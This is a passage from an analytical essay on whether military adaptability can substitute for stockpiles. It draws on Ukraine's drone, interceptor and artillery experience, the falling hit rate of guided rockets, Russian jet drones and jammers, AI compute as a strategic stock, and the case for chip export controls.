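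These drones are precise compared with shells, but Ukraine still needs millions of them. In January 2026 Zelensky set a target of 50,000 Russian losses a month, according to 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026). If Ukraine met that target all year using all 7 million drones planned for 2026, it would use about 12 drones for each Russian soldier killed or wounded. This is not a hit rate, because many drones are used for reconnaissance or to attack vehicles.

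FPV drones are nevertheless the best evidence for adaptability. Ukraine began using them in large numbers because it was short of artillery ammunition, as *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) recounts. The drones were a cheaper substitute that Ukraine could make domestically, but it then had to produce them by the million.

Drones did not replace shells either. Forces News' *Ukraine 'can't concentrate' forces due to Russia's precision warfare, expert says* reports that Russia was firing 10,000 to 15,000 shells a day and Ukraine 3,000 to 4,000, and that both sides were already relying less on conventional artillery. Even 3,000 a day is more than a million shells a year. In Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*, the deputy defence minister, Serhii Boiev, asks allies to spend about 80 per cent of their military aid on air defence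 and its missiles, Ukrainian drones, and longer-range shells. Apart from the launchers and radars, these are mostly things an army uses up.

People are scarce too. Andrii Tkachuk, a Ukrainian major, told 24 Канал that the drone forces had held a big recruiting campaign because Ukraine lost some of its drone advantage in 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia began using small drones systematically against supply routes along the whole front that year. A drone needs a trained crew unless AI can fly it, so software may eventually help more by reducing the need for crews than by making each drone more accurate.

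RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* argues that armies should ask how to combine tools to maximise the enemy's relative losses. This fits the evidence better than treating drones and artillery as rivals. Drones find the enemy and hit moving vehicles, while artillery keeps infantry under cover and can fire in weather that grounds small drones.

### How long an advantage lasts

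Physical weapons can also lose value in storage, when the enemy learns to stop them. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that the American GMLRS guided rocket hit its target nearly 70 per cent of the time in 2022, about 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 per cent in 2025. Researchers from RUSI, a British defence institute, collected these Ukrainian military figures. At those rates, ten hits took about 14 rockets in 2022 and 125 in 2025. The hit rate fell by about half each year on average, a much faster loss than for the exploits in RAND's data. So cyber tools are less unusual in losing value than they seem, at least compared with physical weapons that the enemy faces every week.

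The rocket also shows how adaptation creates a need for stockpiles. As Russian defences improved, Ukraine had to send more weapons to achieve the same effect. Militarnyi reports that Ukraine often launches more than 100 drones along one line of approach to exhaust the defences there before sending the cruise missiles or larger drones meant to destroy the target. Such an attack requires enough drones to expend on the defences, as well as careful coordination.

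The air war over Ukrainian cities shows the pace of adaptation more clearly. Russia launched nearly 7,500 attack drones in May 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95 per cent, partly because of small interceptor drones that cost about $2,300 each. Russia responded with faster drones. Ukrainian military data in Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap* show that it launched about 450 of them in June and 2,850 in August. They flew at 240 to 500 kilometres an hour, while the older type flew at less than 200. When Ukraine tested new interceptors in early July, several became hard to control at high speed and some crashed.

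Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, writes that Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60 per cent of the jet drones at first, but nearly 80 per cent by early December. Ukraine therefore took about half a year to recover much of the interception rate it had lost. At a rate of 95 per cent, about 375 of May's 7,500 drones would have got through. At 55 per cent, about 1,280 of August's 2,850 jet drones would have got through, and even at the December rate about 640 would have. Russia gained more by changing its drone than by launching thousands of the old one, which supports Fedorov. But Russia also had to build the new drones in quantity, and Ukrainian intelligence estimates that it now makes about 3,000 a month.

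Vivdych (2026) explains in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that cheap interceptors make Ukraine's whole air defence affordable, because without them it would have to spend scarce missiles on drones. Ukraine has no similarly cheap defence against Russian ballistic missiles. Muchitsch calls this its most dangerous gap, and improvisation has not closed it so far.

Some responses take much less than half a year. Lebanon24, carrying a Reuters report from July 2026, describes Russian jammers that disrupt Starlink, the satellite internet service many Ukrainian drone pilots rely on. Ukrainian forces destroyed one within hours of finding it. But Ukraine had found only about ten, each covering some 20 square kilometres, or about 200 in total. The analyst Rob Lee said that Russia might make the drone campaign difficult if it built more. Because each jammer covers a small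 area, their wider effect depends on how many Russia can produce.

The analyst Thomas Withington says in Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) that "any advantage you get is temporary." Ukraine tries to change quickly. It approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Approved models may not be used at the front, however, and hundreds of slightly different models make it harder to train soldiers and supply spare parts.

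Each side has gained leads and the other has answered them, which looks like a dynamic equilibrium. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* calls this the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. The equilibrium is not peaceful, and Ukraine could not maintain it alone. Its allies provide much of the money and the air-defence missiles, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) mentions a deal to share battlefield data with Britain to develop AI drone swarms. Coordination with allies has therefore given Ukraine access to other countries' stocks.

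### Whether compute is a stockpile

A state has to acquire AI chips, like artillery shells, before it needs them, and the number it has limits how many AI systems it can run at once. But a shell can be fired only once, while a chip can run continuously for years. Chips also need electricity, so a country short of power can own more chips than it can use.

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI compute could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They note that the developers who first reached important levels of ability had invested enormous computing resources. Newer models also solve harder problems when given more computing time before answering. But better algorithms have brought fast progress too, and a country might spend too much on the wrong kind of AI and end up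 weaker. OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments treating compute as a source of national power, but Pruet, Makanju and colleagues leave the question open.

One proposed measurement, National Inference Compute, is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Another, Compute Mobilization Latency, is the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and when that capacity becomes available. This delay matters because most chips in the United States belong to companies with other customers.

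Suppose one country can use 5 million chips but needs six months to redirect them to war work, while its rival has 1 million and needs two weeks. When the first country starts, its rival will have been doing war work for five and a half months. The first country's total would catch up about seven months and ten days into the war. In a shorter war, the rival would get more out of its chips, provided that it had a use for the work.

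Compute also makes a force more adaptable. A state that has to find 80 new exploits a year instead of 20 will use AI for much of the search, as it will for testing new drone designs or sorting combat footage. If so, a state with plenty of chips can do without some other stockpiles, because it can replace what it uses faster. The Kyiv Independent makes a more limited version of this point about electronic warfare in Ukraine, where keeping up with Russian drones requires access to advanced chips.

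The best argument for export controls is that if compute limits how fast a rival can adapt, restricting its chips weakens it in every contest that involves AI, including ones nobody has foreseen. Chips are also the hardest part of the American lead to copy.

Chip controls delay a rival's first use of a capability and, for as long as they hold, reduce the scale on which the rival can use it. Better algorithms can make up for missing chips, as is often argued, but only for a fixed task. If controls leave China with a fifth of America's compute and algorithms halve the compute needed for a given task every year, then in about 2.3 years China can do what America does today. But America can use the better algorithms too, so it keeps its fivefold advantage in scale.

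Whether scale matters depends on the task. One copy of a model may be enough to find a particular flaw or design a decoy, but watching every network in a country takes a great many. Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and they can't help an American force that is slow to use what it has. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared such a force to someone facing a feast with his jaw wired shut. The case for controls seems fairly strong in a long competition but weak in a crisis, when the chips that matter are those already installed and ready for military use.

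### When a force can do without stocks

The stock a force needs depends on how fast it uses things up and how long it must wait for something better:

stock needed = daily use × days until enough replacements arrive

Suppose an army uses 200 interceptors a day, and designing and mass-producing a new type takes 150 days. It needs 30,000 of the old type to cover the wait, assuming they still work well enough. If it can cut the wait to 50 days, it needs only 10,000. Adapting faster reduces the stockpile it needs by two-thirds, but with no stockpile at all it could lose the war in the first week, before the new type arrives.

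Adaptability comes closest to replacing stockpiles in cyberspace, where copying a new tool costs almost nothing and old tools may soon stop working. It can also make up for a shortage of a particular weapon when a cheap substitute exists, as when Ukraine used FPV drones in place of some of the shells it lacked. Adaptability depends on stockpiles when an army needs thousands of a physical object, or when nobody has found a cheap way to counter a threat, as with ballistic missiles. Raw materials, factories and trained crews are also stocks of a kind, and Ukraine's ability to adapt quickly would have been worth much less without them.

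Whether adaptability outweighs stockpiles depends as much on the length of the war as on the weapon. Ukraine took about half a year to recover most of its defence against jet drones, and it survived in the meantime. In a six-week war over Taiwan, both sides would mostly fight with what they had on the first day, apart from changes to software and tactics. A rival's ability to adapt may therefore not deter a government that expects to win quickly.

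A rival may not notice a state's ability to adapt. Satellite images show missile launchers and ships, but not how fast an army will learn. A state that relies on adaptability can therefore be stronger than it looks and still get attacked, as Ukraine was in 2022. To deter a rival, it probably needs enough visible weapons to make a quick victory look unlikely, even if adaptation would decide a longer war.
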